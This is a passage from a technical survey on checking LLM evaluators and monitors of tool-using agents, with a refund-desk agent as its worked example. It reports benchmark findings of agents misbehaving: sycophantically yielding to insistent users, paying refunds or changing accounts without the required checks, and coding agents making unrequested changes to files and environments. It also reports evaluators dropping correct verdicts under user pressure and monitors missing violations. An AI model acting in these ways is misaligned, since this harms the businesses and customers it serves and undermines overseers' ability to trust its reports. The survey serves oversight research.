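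| Li, Menon and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | The response's stance on the user's conduct or opinion | 70 responses of each kind, majority of three people | kappa 0.775 (conduct) and 0.765 (opinion) |

These figures can't be used to rank the evaluators, because the tasks differ. GPT-4.1 had the easiest task because it only had to label the position each response took. The researchers then measured sycophancy by comparing two positions, so GPT-4.1 never had to decide whether a shift was justified. But each comparison depends on two labels, and an error in either can create a false shift or hide a real one, so the kappas overstate the reliability of the final measure. Li, Menon and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the majority of five judgements for the narrator version.

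Jain and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, so that any suggestion that the user did something wrong makes a response not sycophantic. Suppose a user ignored a friend's birthday, and the model replies that a text message would have been nice but that the friend is being childish. This reply passes under their definition but could fail under the rubric of Huang and colleagues, because its criticism of the user is hardly a meaningful qualification.

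A five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement. Kimi K2 Thinking gave the same score as the annotator in only 54% of cases, but was within one point in 84%. One-point differences become errors when they cross the cut-off at 3. People also disagreed with each other. In a separate set of 40 responses, pairs of annotators had an average weighted kappa of 0.56, a measure that penalises large differences more than small ones. The evaluator reached 0.66 against the annotators' median score. Comparing an evaluator with a median or majority removes some of the annotators' individual quirks, which helps its agreement in three of the four studies but not in the 50-response check.

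The agreement figures also depend on which cases were included. Huang and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of sycophantic and non-sycophantic verdicts in their sample. If 80% of responses had been sycophantic and the evaluator had been equally accurate on both kinds, the same 86.4% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.63 instead of 0.73. The study also excluded the 7.2% of cases labelled unclear. Counting those as disagreements would lower raw agreement to about 80%.

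The small sample may explain much of the remaining difference. The kappa of 0.54 is based on only 50 responses, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.8, which includes every other kappa in the table.

The disagreements that Huang and colleagues examined most often involved responses that acknowledged the user's feelings without clearly endorsing the user's view, or that gave partial support followed by a qualification. Both kinds of response fall on the boundary between empathy and sycophancy, so more capable evaluators won't necessarily resolve the disagreements. A team could instead write down how it wants such cases labelled, with examples.

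Errors that look modest in an agreement study can have a large effect on a benchmark. The precision and recall that Pulipaka and colleagues report imply that the annotator found 31 of the 50 responses sycophantic. The evaluator flagged 25 of these, and also 5 of the 19 that the annotator considered acceptable, a false-alarm rate of 26%. The benchmark collects three responses to each question and counts a failure if the evaluator flags any of them. If false alarms were independent, a model that was never sycophantic would therefore still fail

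1 − (14/19)³ ≈ 60%

of the questions. GPT-5.2, the best of the 18 models tested, failed 59%.

GPT-5.2 may still have been sycophantic at times. The estimate rests on 19 responses, and false alarms on the same question probably cluster, which would lower the 60%. The ranking of models also looks sound, since human preferences among eight of them closely matched it (a correlation of −0.88 between preference and failure rate). But the median failure rate of 97.8% isn't a reliable measure of how often the models were sycophantic, especially because the team selected questions that provoked failures.

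### Reading the model's activations

Another kind of detector doesn't judge text at all. It reads the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes a conversation. The simplest version is a linear probe:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one point in the text, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for examples labelled sycophantic and low for the rest. It does not change the model being monitored.

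A probe takes very little compute to run and could raise a warning before the agent sends the money. However, it needs access to the model's internals, which a shop that uses a model through an API usually doesn't have. It also returns a score without a critique and learns any mistakes in its training labels.

If every sycophantic example in a set of paired conversations has an insistent customer and every clean example has a calm one, a probe trained on them can learn to detect insistence instead of sycophancy. The training set also needs runs in which the customer insists and the agent holds firm. None of the four agreement studies compares a probe with a text-reading evaluator on the same human labels, so they don't show which is more accurate.

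### Sycophancy in agents that use tools

All this evidence comes from chat or from questions about images. Pulipaka and colleagues leave tool-using agents to future work, and none of the human checks above covers a run with tool calls. It is therefore uncertain how well the results apply to the refund desk.

Sycophancy should in one respect be easier to judge in agents than in chat. Reasonable people disagree about whether someone behaved badly towards a friend, but the refund agent has a written policy, and the trajectory shows whether the agent read it before paying. The third condition is therefore much easier to settle, so people and evaluators could well agree more often than they do in chat.

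Sycophancy is in some ways harder to detect in agents. An agent can give way in words while acting correctly, or explain a rule firmly and then break it, so an evaluator has to judge the message and the action separately. The cue that prompts the sycophancy may also come many steps before the action, or may be in the agent's notes on a customer rather than in the conversation. Jain and colleagues found that a profile distilled from about two weeks of a person's chats raised sycophancy by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 12 points when the model received the chats themselves.

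Existing agent tests could supply much of the missing evidence. On τ-bench, for example, researchers could give the simulated customer two scripts of equal length, one neutral and one insistent, and count wrongful refunds under each. They wouldn't need an evaluator for that count, but they would need one to find the runs in which the agent refused the refund while agreeing with the customer's false claim.

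### Whether evaluators are sycophantic too

Evaluators can also face social pressure, because the person asking for a verdict may hope for a particular one. For example, a developer who has just fixed an agent would like to hear that its runs have no faults.

Three of the models that Islam and colleagues tested also served as judges. When a user disputed their correct answers in a second message, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's wrong answer in 51.2% of cases, GPT-5.4 Mini in 44.0% and Gemini 3 Flash in 23.6%, averaged over five kinds of pressure. Models chosen as judges can therefore abandon a correct answer when someone challenges it. These figures don't discredit the three models' labels, however, because nobody applied this pressure while they were judging.

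Two experiments come closer, because they asked models for verdicts on conduct. Huang and colleagues used Reddit posts whose posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. For some of these posts, adding a plea to be told that the poster wasn't in the wrong raised the share of favourable verdicts by 15.3 percentage points, and two rewordings of the plea raised it by an average of 14.2. An instruction to judge independently lowered the share by only 4.2 points. The narrator experiment by Li, Menon and colleagues is consistent with this, since models were more critical of a stranger than of the person they were addressing.

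Neither experiment tested how an evaluator responds when someone disputes its verdict on an agent's run. A suitable test would start with runs that have reliable labels. After each verdict, a simulated developer would object, sometimes with no new evidence and sometimes by pointing to a step that the evaluator had overlooked. A good evaluator would keep its correct verdicts when the objection contains no new evidence, and change its wrong ones when shown the overlooked step. The test should measure both, because an evaluator that never changes a verdict would also keep all its correct ones.

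Until such results exist, some easy precautions make sense. A developer can present each run as the work of an unnamed agent and avoid mentioning the verdict they hope for. If someone disputes a verdict, a fresh evaluation that includes any new evidence is probably safer than continuing the same conversation, where the user's displeasure could sway the evaluator.

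## Detecting broken rules

To check whether an agent followed the refund desk's procedure, somebody has to split the procedure into separate rules. For each rule, they have to decide when it applies, what evidence in the run shows compliance, and whether ordinary code can find that evidence or a model has to judge it.

### Turning a policy into checks

An instruction such as "check the order and refund the correct amount" contains two rules, and an agent can follow one while breaking the other. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits each rule for its web agents to a single constraint, such as not clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step. It also drops rules that are too broad or impossible to verify.

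Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent must confirm each refund with the customer. Four of its rules then become these checks:

| Rule | When it applies | Evidence of compliance | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check eligibility before paying | The agent calls the payment tool | An earlier check on the same order returned "eligible" | Code |
| Refund exactly the authorised amount | The agent calls the payment tool | The two amounts match | Code |
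| Confirm with the customer before paying | The agent calls the payment tool | The customer agreed after the agent named the amount | Code, then a model |
| Claim nothing that the tool results don't support | The agent sends a reply | Each claim matches an observation | A model |

The eligibility rule is about order, so finding both tool calls somewhere in the run isn't enough. For a refund of order o at step t, the check is

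refund(o) at step t ⇒ there is a step s < t at which check(o) returned "eligible"

An agent that pays first and checks afterwards fails, and so does one that checks a different order.

An agent breaks the confirmation rule by omitting a step, so the check needs a deadline because there is no wrong message or tool call to find. The agent may ask for confirmation at any time before the payment, so it breaks the rule only when it pays, and the payment is the natural step to blame. Code can collect the customer's messages between the agent's statement of the amount and the payment. If there are none, the agent broke the rule. Otherwise, a model reads those few lines and decides whether a reply like "fine, whatever" counts as agreement. That should be much easier than judging a forty-step run against a whole policy.

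Deciding when a rule applies also changes the measured violation rate. If an agent handles 1,000 requests, pays refunds in 100 and skips the required eligibility check in 20 of those, it breaks the rule in 2% of all runs but in 20% of the runs where the rule applies.

The exact wording of a rule matters too. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ban on attempting an action and a ban on completing it can lead to different verdicts on the same failed tool call. If the agent tries to pay without the eligibility check and the payment tool returns an error, no money has moved, so the shop has to decide whether the attempt alone breaks the rule.

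### Extracting the rules automatically

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's own instructions and then checks runs against them. A model, GPT-5 mini, reads the instructions and tool descriptions and writes several lists:

- output rules, on what the agent may tell the customer and how;
- transition rules, on the order and combination of steps;
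- forbidden sequences of tool calls;
- argument rules, on the values that the agent may pass to a tool.

The model may include only rules that the source material states explicitly. For the airline agent in τ²-bench, it produced 68 output rules and 36 transition rules. It also predicts, from the customer's request, which tool calls the task should need and how the task should end. GPT-5 mini then scores the run from 0 to 100 on each list and on the predictions. The overall score is

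S = min( lowest critical score, Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ )

Here sᵢ is the score on list i and wᵢ is its weight. The first term stops good scores on minor lists from hiding a serious failure.

Sharma and colleagues checked 424 τ²-bench runs by three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of 58 Claude runs with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation.

That percentage sounds worse than it is. In 449 of the 723 instances the paper counts, Claude wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but few customers would notice. The paper links these figures to 128 of Claude's 140 runs. If all 128 contain this fault, so do at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs, and at most two of the 48 were counted solely because of a different fault.

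Some rarer violations matter more. In seven instances, o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity. The other two models never did this. All three had similar outcome scores, so a developer who compared only those scores would have missed the difference.

AgentPex also penalises agents for departing from the plan its model predicted, even though a departure doesn't necessarily break a rule. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled a customer's two duplicate bookings but lost marks for not fetching the records again afterwards. Rechecking may be good practice, but that requirement came from the predicted plan and isn't among the extracted rules that the paper quotes.

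The human checks of AgentPex were small. Annotators found no false alarms among 13 flagged violations, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about one in five. They reviewed only two verdicts of compliance, so the check gives almost no information about missed violations. They also judged nine of ten extracted rules fully faithful to the instructions, while the tenth lacked its condition. Such an omission can cause many false alarms. If "escalate if the order isn't eligible" loses its condition, every ordinary refund counts as a violation.

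Each run took about nine model calls and 139 seconds, and cost about two cents. That is fine for reviewing finished runs but too slow when a payment has to wait for the result. Much of the work doesn't need a model. A few lines of code could find every message that combines text with a tool call, and Sharma and colleagues recommend separating rules that code can check from those that need judgement.

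### Planting violations in dialogues

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how many broken rules evaluators miss, using 318 simulated call-centre dialogues with planted violations for airline, healthcare and insurance companies. On average, a dialogue has about 17 turns and 3.7 violations. The agent follows a corrupted copy of the company's guidelines, and the evaluator receives the original.

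To corrupt a guideline, a model rewrites it so that no reply can satisfy both versions. Replacing "at most three options" with "two options" doesn't qualify, because a reply with two options satisfies both. The agent then answers under the new version. One model confirms that the agent's behaviour changed, and another looks for a violation of the original guideline. The team keeps the rewrite only if the model looking for a violation fails to notice one.

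Each dialogue uses rewritten versions of 30% of the guidelines in its workflow. Half the time, it also uses a rewritten version of a conditional guideline, such as one on when to transfer a caller to a human. A simulated caller steers the conversation towards the rewritten guidelines, and a separate model selects the guideline that governs each turn, which determines the labels.

The filter is designed to make the violations hard to detect, so the scores probably understate how well evaluators would detect ordinary ones. It may also let in some wrong labels, since a model that finds no violation is sometimes right.

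In this table, the "violations" columns give the share of violating turns that each evaluator flagged. The "whole dialogue" columns give the share of dialogues in which the evaluator labelled every turn correctly and named the right guideline each time.

| Evaluator | Violations: health | Violations: insurance | Violations: airline | Whole dialogue: health | Whole dialogue: insurance | Whole dialogue: airline |
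|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.8% | 95.3% | 90.6% | 57.1% | 51.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 83.9% | 81.1% | 28.4% | 30.0% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 88.9% | 81.8% | 39.4% | 28.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 32.0% | 28.2% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 88.7% | 86.6% | 88.5% | 45.7% | 39.4% | 51.5% |

The whole-dialogue scores make the evaluators seem less accurate than they are. An evaluator with a 95% chance of judging each turn correctly would get all 17 turns right only about 42% of the time.

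Fine-tuning greatly improved Qwen3-8B's ability to detect violations. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,400 airline examples with reasoning written by GPT-5, and it beat GPT-5 on every reported measure. It found violations in healthcare and insurance, which its training didn't include, almost as well as in airline cases. Gemini 3 Pro still found more violations in all three fields. The training and test examples came from the same pipeline, so the fine-tuned model may have partly learned to recognise that pipeline's violations.

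Training on other kinds of judgement did little to help models detect violations. Of nine models trained to rate answers, including Selene Mini, the best detected only about half of the violations.

Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's errors by hand. In 180 of its 256 errors on turns that broke a guideline (70%), GPT-5 had matched the turn to the wrong guideline. The agent's behaviour resembled what another stage of the procedure required, so GPT-5 judged it by that stage and marked it as compliant. In another 41 errors, GPT-5 accepted behaviour that was similar but not equivalent to what the guideline required, such as continuing the conversation instead of transferring it to a human.

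Choosing the wrong guideline also accounted for 119 of 208 errors on compliant turns, though not all of these were false alarms. For example, GPT-5 matched one polite goodbye to the guideline on transferring callers but correctly found no violation.

These errors are a good reason to decide in advance when each rule applies. At the refund desk, three of the four rules in the earlier table apply whenever the agent calls the payment tool, so the evaluator doesn't have to make that decision for them.

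### Dividing the work between code and a model

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, test whether coding agents stay within the limits of a task, such as completing one function or moving it to another file. Their benchmark has about 7,400 tasks and 11 checks. Code does seven of the checks by parsing the program or comparing files before and after the run. For example, it detects files that the agent created without being asked. A model reads the log and does the other four:

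- file reads: whether the agent read all the files it needed and no others;
- environment integrity: whether it made unnecessary changes to its environment, such as installing packages;
- resource exhaustion: whether it wasted resources, for example by repeating a failing command;
- instruction following: whether it did what the user asked.

Three annotators labelled each of 200 runs on these four points, and their majority vote became the gold label. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with that label, with kappa in brackets.

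| Evaluator | File reads | Environment integrity | Resource exhaustion | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% (0.85) | 92.5% (−0.01) | 93.5% (−0.02) | 72.0% (0.37) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% (0.08) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 68.5% (−0.12) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) | 70.5% (−0.03) |

Do and colleagues conclude that evaluators agree strongly with people on the first three checks but struggle with instruction following. They argue that this check is harder because an evaluator has to track every action through a long log and work out whether the combined result meets the requirements. For the other checks, a single logged command can sometimes be decisive.

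The kappas are less favourable. Do and colleagues attribute the values near zero to the rarity of violations, which makes chance agreement very high. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't show that the evaluators detect violations reliably.

On environment integrity, Claude disagreed with people on only 4 of 200 runs. With so few disagreements, kappa can be negative only if Claude and the annotators never flagged the same run. The annotators must therefore have found between one and three violations, and Claude missed them all. Gemini disagreed on 15 runs and also shared no flags with the annotators, so at least 12 of its flags were false alarms. (This assumes that the kappas cover the same 200 runs as the percentages.)

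Gemini was the evaluator for the whole benchmark. One of the paper's main findings, that an agent compromised its environment in 53% of runs on one group of tasks, therefore needs independent confirmation. By contrast, Gemini's kappa of 0.85 on file reads is good evidence that it can check for them.

Checks done by code don't depend on a model's judgement. In code-generation tasks, one such comparison found that GPT-5, running in the OpenHands framework, changed the documentation text inside the function in 59.3% of runs, although the task didn't call for it. The comparison doesn't show whether the change did any harm. Code could perhaps take over the file-read check as well, since Smyth and colleagues used a program to identify which files their agents had read.

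### Models that take the policy as input

Scout and TrajAD each learned a fixed definition of a fault. Other fine-tuned models take the policy as input along with the run, so a shop can change a rule without retraining the model.

Wen and colleagues trained one such model, PolicyGuard-4B, for web agents. They collected 733 runs on simulated websites, including shops, maps and a forum. GPT-4o wrote candidate rules, and the researchers kept 2,195 of them. They matched rules with runs to make about 60,000 pairs and used roughly four fifths for training. People labelled a sample, a larger model labelled the rest by imitating their labels, and people reviewed the doubtful cases.

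PolicyGuard-4B returns only "violation" or "no violation". It was right on 90.1% of test pairs and took 22.5 milliseconds per pair on a data-centre graphics processor. An untrained model of the same size scored 69.0%. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 90.5% but took 305 milliseconds.

The training and test runs were separate, but the same rule could appear in both sets. A better test of accuracy on unseen policies excluded one type of website at a time from training, along with the rules written for it. Average accuracy was 90.8% on the excluded sites and 93.3% on those included in training. However, the same procedure produced all the rules, and a company's own policy may be written quite differently.

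PolicyGuard-4B made 1,091 errors, of which 90.3% were missed violations. If violations are as common in the test set as in the whole benchmark (42.4%), the model missed about one violation in five and raised a false alarm on fewer than 2% of the pairs without a violation. The violations it missed often included skipped final confirmations, so the shop should test such a model on its own confirmation rule before relying on it.

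PolicyGuard-4B is fast enough to check actions before the agent carries them out. In a live simulation, it blocked 72% of the violating actions the agent proposed, and the agent then tried again. The share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 10.2% to 16.3%.

Its ability to predict violations early is less certain. Given only the first step of a run, it was right 91.0% of the time, but Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that rarely flags anything, was right 90.9% of the time. Most of this accuracy probably comes from how few violations occur so early.

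Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard, a model that accepts policies of 1 to 100 rules and identifies the ones the agent broke. Some of its 10,939 training examples show the same run under different policies, so that an action is allowed under one and forbidden under the other. Others keep the policy and change what the agent did. This variation should make the model less likely to learn that a particular action is always wrong.

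Feng and colleagues compared the model with other evaluators on their own test and on DynaBench. The team that made DynaBench also made DynaGuard, another model that takes a policy as input.

| Evaluator | AdaGuard's own test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard (8 billion parameters) | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard (8 billion parameters) | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Jev | 82.4% | 83.6% |

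Each fine-tuned model did much better on the test released with it. The new rules may not explain all of AdaGuard's drop on DynaBench, which may also be unfamiliar to it because DynaGuard focuses on conversations rather than tool use. Jev, the commercial decision model described earlier, gave a separate probability for each rule and was about equally accurate on both tests.

On its own test, AdaGuard identified the complete set of broken rules in 77.1% of cases. It writes an analysis before its verdict, so it will normally be slower than PolicyGuard-4B on similar hardware. The fine-tuned judge from CompliBench also learned to write out its reasoning.

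*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard on tool calls labelled under ten families of policies. The guard prevented more violations than only putting the policy in the agent's prompt.

Models trained to detect harmful content can't replace any of these. An agent that buys alcohol, for example, may well break a company's purchasing policy without producing harmful content. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, four versions of Llama Guard scored between 42% and 58%, mostly because they gave nearly every run the same label.

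### Ambiguous and conflicting rules

When a person disputes a verdict, the problem may be the rule rather than the evaluator. Wen and colleagues had people relabel 287 of their pairs. The new labels matched the originals 89.8% of the time, and most disagreements came from ambiguous rules or runs. Small differences between evaluators that score around 90% on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

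The refund desk's confirmation rule is ambiguous in this way. If a customer begins with "please refund my kettle", one reader may think she has already confirmed the refund. Another may object that she hasn't agreed to the amount. As with borderline cases of sycophancy, the shop has to choose one reading and add the case to the rule as an example.

In a less obvious case from CompliBench, an agent told a caller that it would send all document links through the current call. It repeated this a few lines later, although the guideline referred to the contact channel that the caller had selected. GPT-5 flagged the second message, but the gold label marks it as compliant because the agent had established the channel earlier in the call. The agent had done so under a corrupted guideline, so GPT-5's objection is reasonable under the original one. The guidelines would have to specify whether acting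 on an earlier violation counts as a new violation.

Other disputes are about how binding an instruction is. One agent in the AgentPex study correctly added two amounts itself instead of using the required calculator tool. Sharma and colleagues suggest that policies explicitly separate mandatory rules from optional guidance. Without that distinction, skipping the calculator counts as a violation just as skipping an identity check does. They also warn that the same instruction can appear on two of AgentPex's lists, so that one act lowers the score twice.

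Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose the shop requires agents to confirm every refund with the customer, but also to refund recalled products immediately. An agent that handles a recalled kettle must break one of these rules, and an evaluator that checks them separately will flag every such run. Yang and colleagues had two models search their guidelines for overlaps and contradictions, while another model revised the guidelines over ten rounds. The shop could do the same with its policy and then specify which rule takes priority.

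To find out whether the rule or the evaluator is at fault, the shop can give disputed runs to two people who work separately and see only the policy and the run. If they agree with each other but not with the evaluator, the evaluator is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, the shop should rewrite the rule and have the run judged again before counting the disputed judgement as an evaluator error.

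## Measuring agreement with human annotators

To measure an evaluator's usual accuracy, a team needs a validation study, in which people label a sample of runs and the team compares the evaluator's verdicts with those labels. Having two people reread a disputed run settles who was right about that run, but it shows little about the evaluator's usual accuracy, because a fault that the evaluator missed and nobody complained about never becomes a dispute.

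### How to run a validation study

1. Draw runs at random from the work that the evaluator will judge. Hand-picked runs tend to be clearer than ordinary ones.
2. Hide the evaluator's verdicts from the annotators. Someone who has just read a fluent account of a fault is more likely to see the fault.
3. Give the annotators the same material and instructions as the evaluator. Otherwise a disagreement may only mean that one side knew more.
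4. Have two or more people, preferably three, label every run without consulting each other.
5. Measure how well the people agree, then settle their differences by majority vote or discussion.
6. Compare the evaluator with the settled labels.

The third step tests how well the evaluator judges the material it is given. To find out whether its verdicts are true, a team should also have people label the runs using more material, such as the shop's payment records. If the evaluator agrees with people who read only the reply but not with people who also saw the records, the problem is that its input lacks necessary information.

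Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure closely in *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark for agents that act on photos and screenshots from a simulated user. An evaluator, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, decides whether each run succeeded. Without seeing its verdicts, three experts each labelled the same 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent configurations. They used the evaluator's instructions, the completion criteria and a list of the changes in the database. Pairs of experts agreed on 89.3% of runs on average, with a kappa of 0.78.

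The majority vote found 56 failed runs and 44 successful ones. Ma and colleagues compared four evaluators with it:

| Evaluator | Agreement | Kappa | Failed runs it caught | Successful runs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.71 | 96% | 27% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 82% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 84% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 96% | 41% |

Claude and Qwen have nearly the same kappa but make very different mistakes. Ma and colleagues preferred Claude because it almost never marks a failed run as successful, so their published success rates are probably too low. A team that has to investigate every flag might well prefer Qwen.

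### Why human agreement isn't a ceiling

The experts' kappa of 0.78 is a useful reference point for the evaluator. Ma and colleagues describe it as a ceiling, but an evaluator can exceed it.

Suppose half of the runs are faulty and three people each label 90% of them correctly, with independent errors. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

Chance agreement is 0.5, so their kappa is 0.64. Their majority vote is right more often than any one of them:

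0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

An evaluator that is also right 90% of the time, independently of the people, agrees with the majority on

0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 ≈ 0.878

of the runs, for a kappa of 0.76. It is no better than any of the three people, but its kappa is higher because their majority vote is steadier than a single annotator. This can happen in practice too. In the sycophancy study by Pulipaka and colleagues, the evaluator agreed better with the annotators' median score than the annotators agreed with each other.

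A fairer test compares the evaluator and each person with the same reference. An average agreement of 89.3% between pairs of experts is possible only if all three agreed on 84 runs and split two to one on the other 16. On average, then, each expert agreed with the majority on about 95% of runs, while Claude agreed on 86%. The gap is wider than 89% against 86% suggests. (The comparison favours the experts a little, because each one's vote counts towards the majority. A team can avoid this by comparing the evaluator with each expert separately.)

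Agreement can also rise because people and evaluators make the same mistake, as when a confident reply misleads both. High agreement shows that an evaluator judges much as people do, but a team needs other evidence, such as payment records, to check whether the judgements are correct.

### How the base rate changes the statistics

The refund desk's evaluator had a recall of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 on a set in which 30% of runs were faulty. A working agent would probably do better than that. Suppose the shop's agent handles 2,000 requests and 5% of the runs are faulty. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the counts are:

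| | People say faulty | People say clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags | 75 | 190 | 265 |
| Evaluator passes | 25 | 1,710 | 1,735 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Raw agreement is 1,785/2,000, or about 89%. Precision is only 75/265 ≈ 0.28, so nearly three in four flags are false alarms. In general, if π is the share of faulty runs, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

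For kappa, the chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.1325 + 0.95 × 0.8675 ≈ 0.831, which gives

κ = (0.8925 − 0.831) / (1 − 0.831) ≈ 0.36

The same evaluator looks very different at other base rates:

| Runs that are faulty | Raw agreement | Kappa | Precision | Raw agreement if it never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5% | 0.65 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 30% | 85.5% | 0.65 | 0.76 | 70% |
| 5% | 89.3% | 0.36 | 0.28 | 95% |
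| 1% | 89.9% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 99% |

Raw agreement rises as faults become rarer, because the evaluator is better at passing clean runs than at catching faulty ones. When 5% of runs are faulty, it is lower than the agreement of an evaluator that passes every run. In practice, recall and the false-alarm rate may change with the base rate. For instance, an agent that rarely fails may fail in subtler ways, which would lower recall.

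Authors sometimes attribute a low kappa to the rarity of faults. Readers can check this by subtracting the evaluator's false-alarm rate from its recall. The difference is what kappa would be if half of the runs were faulty, because chance agreement would then be 0.5 whatever the evaluator did. If the difference is also small, rarity isn't the main problem.

In the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, a second evaluator checks whether the simulated user behaved plausibly. One annotator found failures in 10 of 100 runs. The evaluator caught 4 of these and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 90 runs, so it agreed with the annotator on 77 runs, with a kappa of only 0.14. The paper attributes the low kappa to the rarity of failures, but at the same error rates, a sample with equal numbers of runs with and without failures would still give a kappa of only about 0.21 (the 0.40 detection rate minus the 0.19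 false-alarm rate). The evaluator therefore seems to be poor at this task, though ten failures are too few for a precise estimate.

A validation study should therefore report all four counts in the table of verdicts against labels, not just kappa or an agreement rate. Readers can use the counts to calculate recall, the false-alarm rate, precision and kappa, and to work out what precision to expect at their own base rate. The study should also report how the team chose the runs, how many people labelled each one, what the annotators saw and how well they agreed.

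Rare faults also make recall hard to measure. A random sample of 200 runs from the shop would contain about ten faulty ones, and if the evaluator caught seven of them, the 95% interval for recall would be roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The shop could instead sample flagged and passed runs separately and weight each group by its size. If its staff read 100 of each, they would find about 28 faults among the flagged runs, enough to estimate precision reasonably well, but only one or two among the passed runs. One fault among the passed runs would imply about 17 missed faults in total and a recall of 0.81, while three would imply 52 missed faults and a recall of 0.59.

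### Rating the evaluator's critiques

Pisupati and colleagues avoided this expense by having people read only runs that an evaluator had flagged. Two agents attempted retail tasks from τ-bench, and one of them also attempted data-science programming tasks from DA-Code. GPT-OSS-120B, at low and high reasoning effort, and Qwen3-235B then judged every step. Three data scientists rated the location and reasoning of each critique. The resulting dataset, Counsel, has 1,131 labelled critiques from 225 runs.

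Adding up the published counts over both benchmarks and both agents gives:

| Evaluator | Flags | Right location | Right location and sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |

The paper's abstract attributes the 88% and 65% quoted earlier to the strongest evaluator, but no evaluator reaches both figures over the whole dataset. The closest match is Qwen3's result on τ-bench runs by an agent that also used Qwen3 (88.5% and 64.4%). Results pooled over the whole dataset are a better guide to what a developer should expect.

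GPT-OSS did better with more reasoning. At high effort it correctly located 362 faults, compared with 266 at low effort, and the annotators rejected 68 of its flags outright, compared with 187 at low effort.

The annotators agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, but this figure comes from only the 15 runs that all three labelled, or about 75 critiques at the dataset's average of five per run. Every other run had a single annotator. The annotators also had to read each critique to rate it, so they couldn't be blind to the verdict. A persuasive but wrong critique might have convinced all three, which would have raised alpha even though their ratings were wrong.

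The annotators rated only flagged steps, so the percentages in the table measure precision, not recall. An evaluator can therefore score well by flagging only the most obvious faults. If each agent attempted each task once, 55 of 280 runs had no flags, and the annotators rated no steps in those runs.

The data can still show which evaluator has the higher recall. All three judged the same steps, so the unknown total number of faults F cancels out:

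recall of A / recall of B = (faults found by A / F) / (faults found by B / F) = faults found by A / faults found by B

GPT-OSS at high effort correctly located 362 faults and Qwen3 located 216, so GPT-OSS had about 1.7 times Qwen3's recall. This difference probably matters more to most developers than Qwen3's three-point lead in precision. On the DA-Code runs, Pisupati and colleagues report 74% higher recall for GPT-OSS, counting only critiques that were fully right (33 against 19). If every correctly located fault counts, the lead falls to 41% (48 against 34).

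### Agreement checks in agent benchmarks

Teams that build agent benchmarks often use an evaluator to score the runs and compare a sample of its verdicts with human labels. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated iPhone whose 26 apps hold one fictional person's messages, bookings and bank records. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same phone but leaves details out of the requests, so the agent has to infer them from the person's history or ask. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on desktop computers and breaks each task into a sequence of subgoals.

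| Study | Evaluator | Human sample | People per run | Kappa between people | Kappa between evaluator and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 runs | 1 | Not measured | 0.94 for whole runs, 0.89 for criteria |
| Jang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Mini | 128 runs | 1 | Not measured | 0.77 for whole runs, 0.69 for criteria |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 100 runs | 3 | 0.78 | 0.71 for whole runs |
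| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 305 tasks | 2 | 0.85 to 0.99 for step labels | Reported as F1 instead |

Ning and colleagues report the highest kappas, but their evaluator was also given the most information. It received a list of criteria, a profile of the fictional user and the details that the user had in mind, such as the time and party size for a restaurant booking. It then checked whether the agent's booking matched. A shop that reviews live requests doesn't have a record of what each user had in mind. The kappa of 0.94 also reflects only three disagreements in 100 runs, and three more would have lowered it to about 0.88. Each run had one annotator, so the study can't show whether two people would have agreed equally well.

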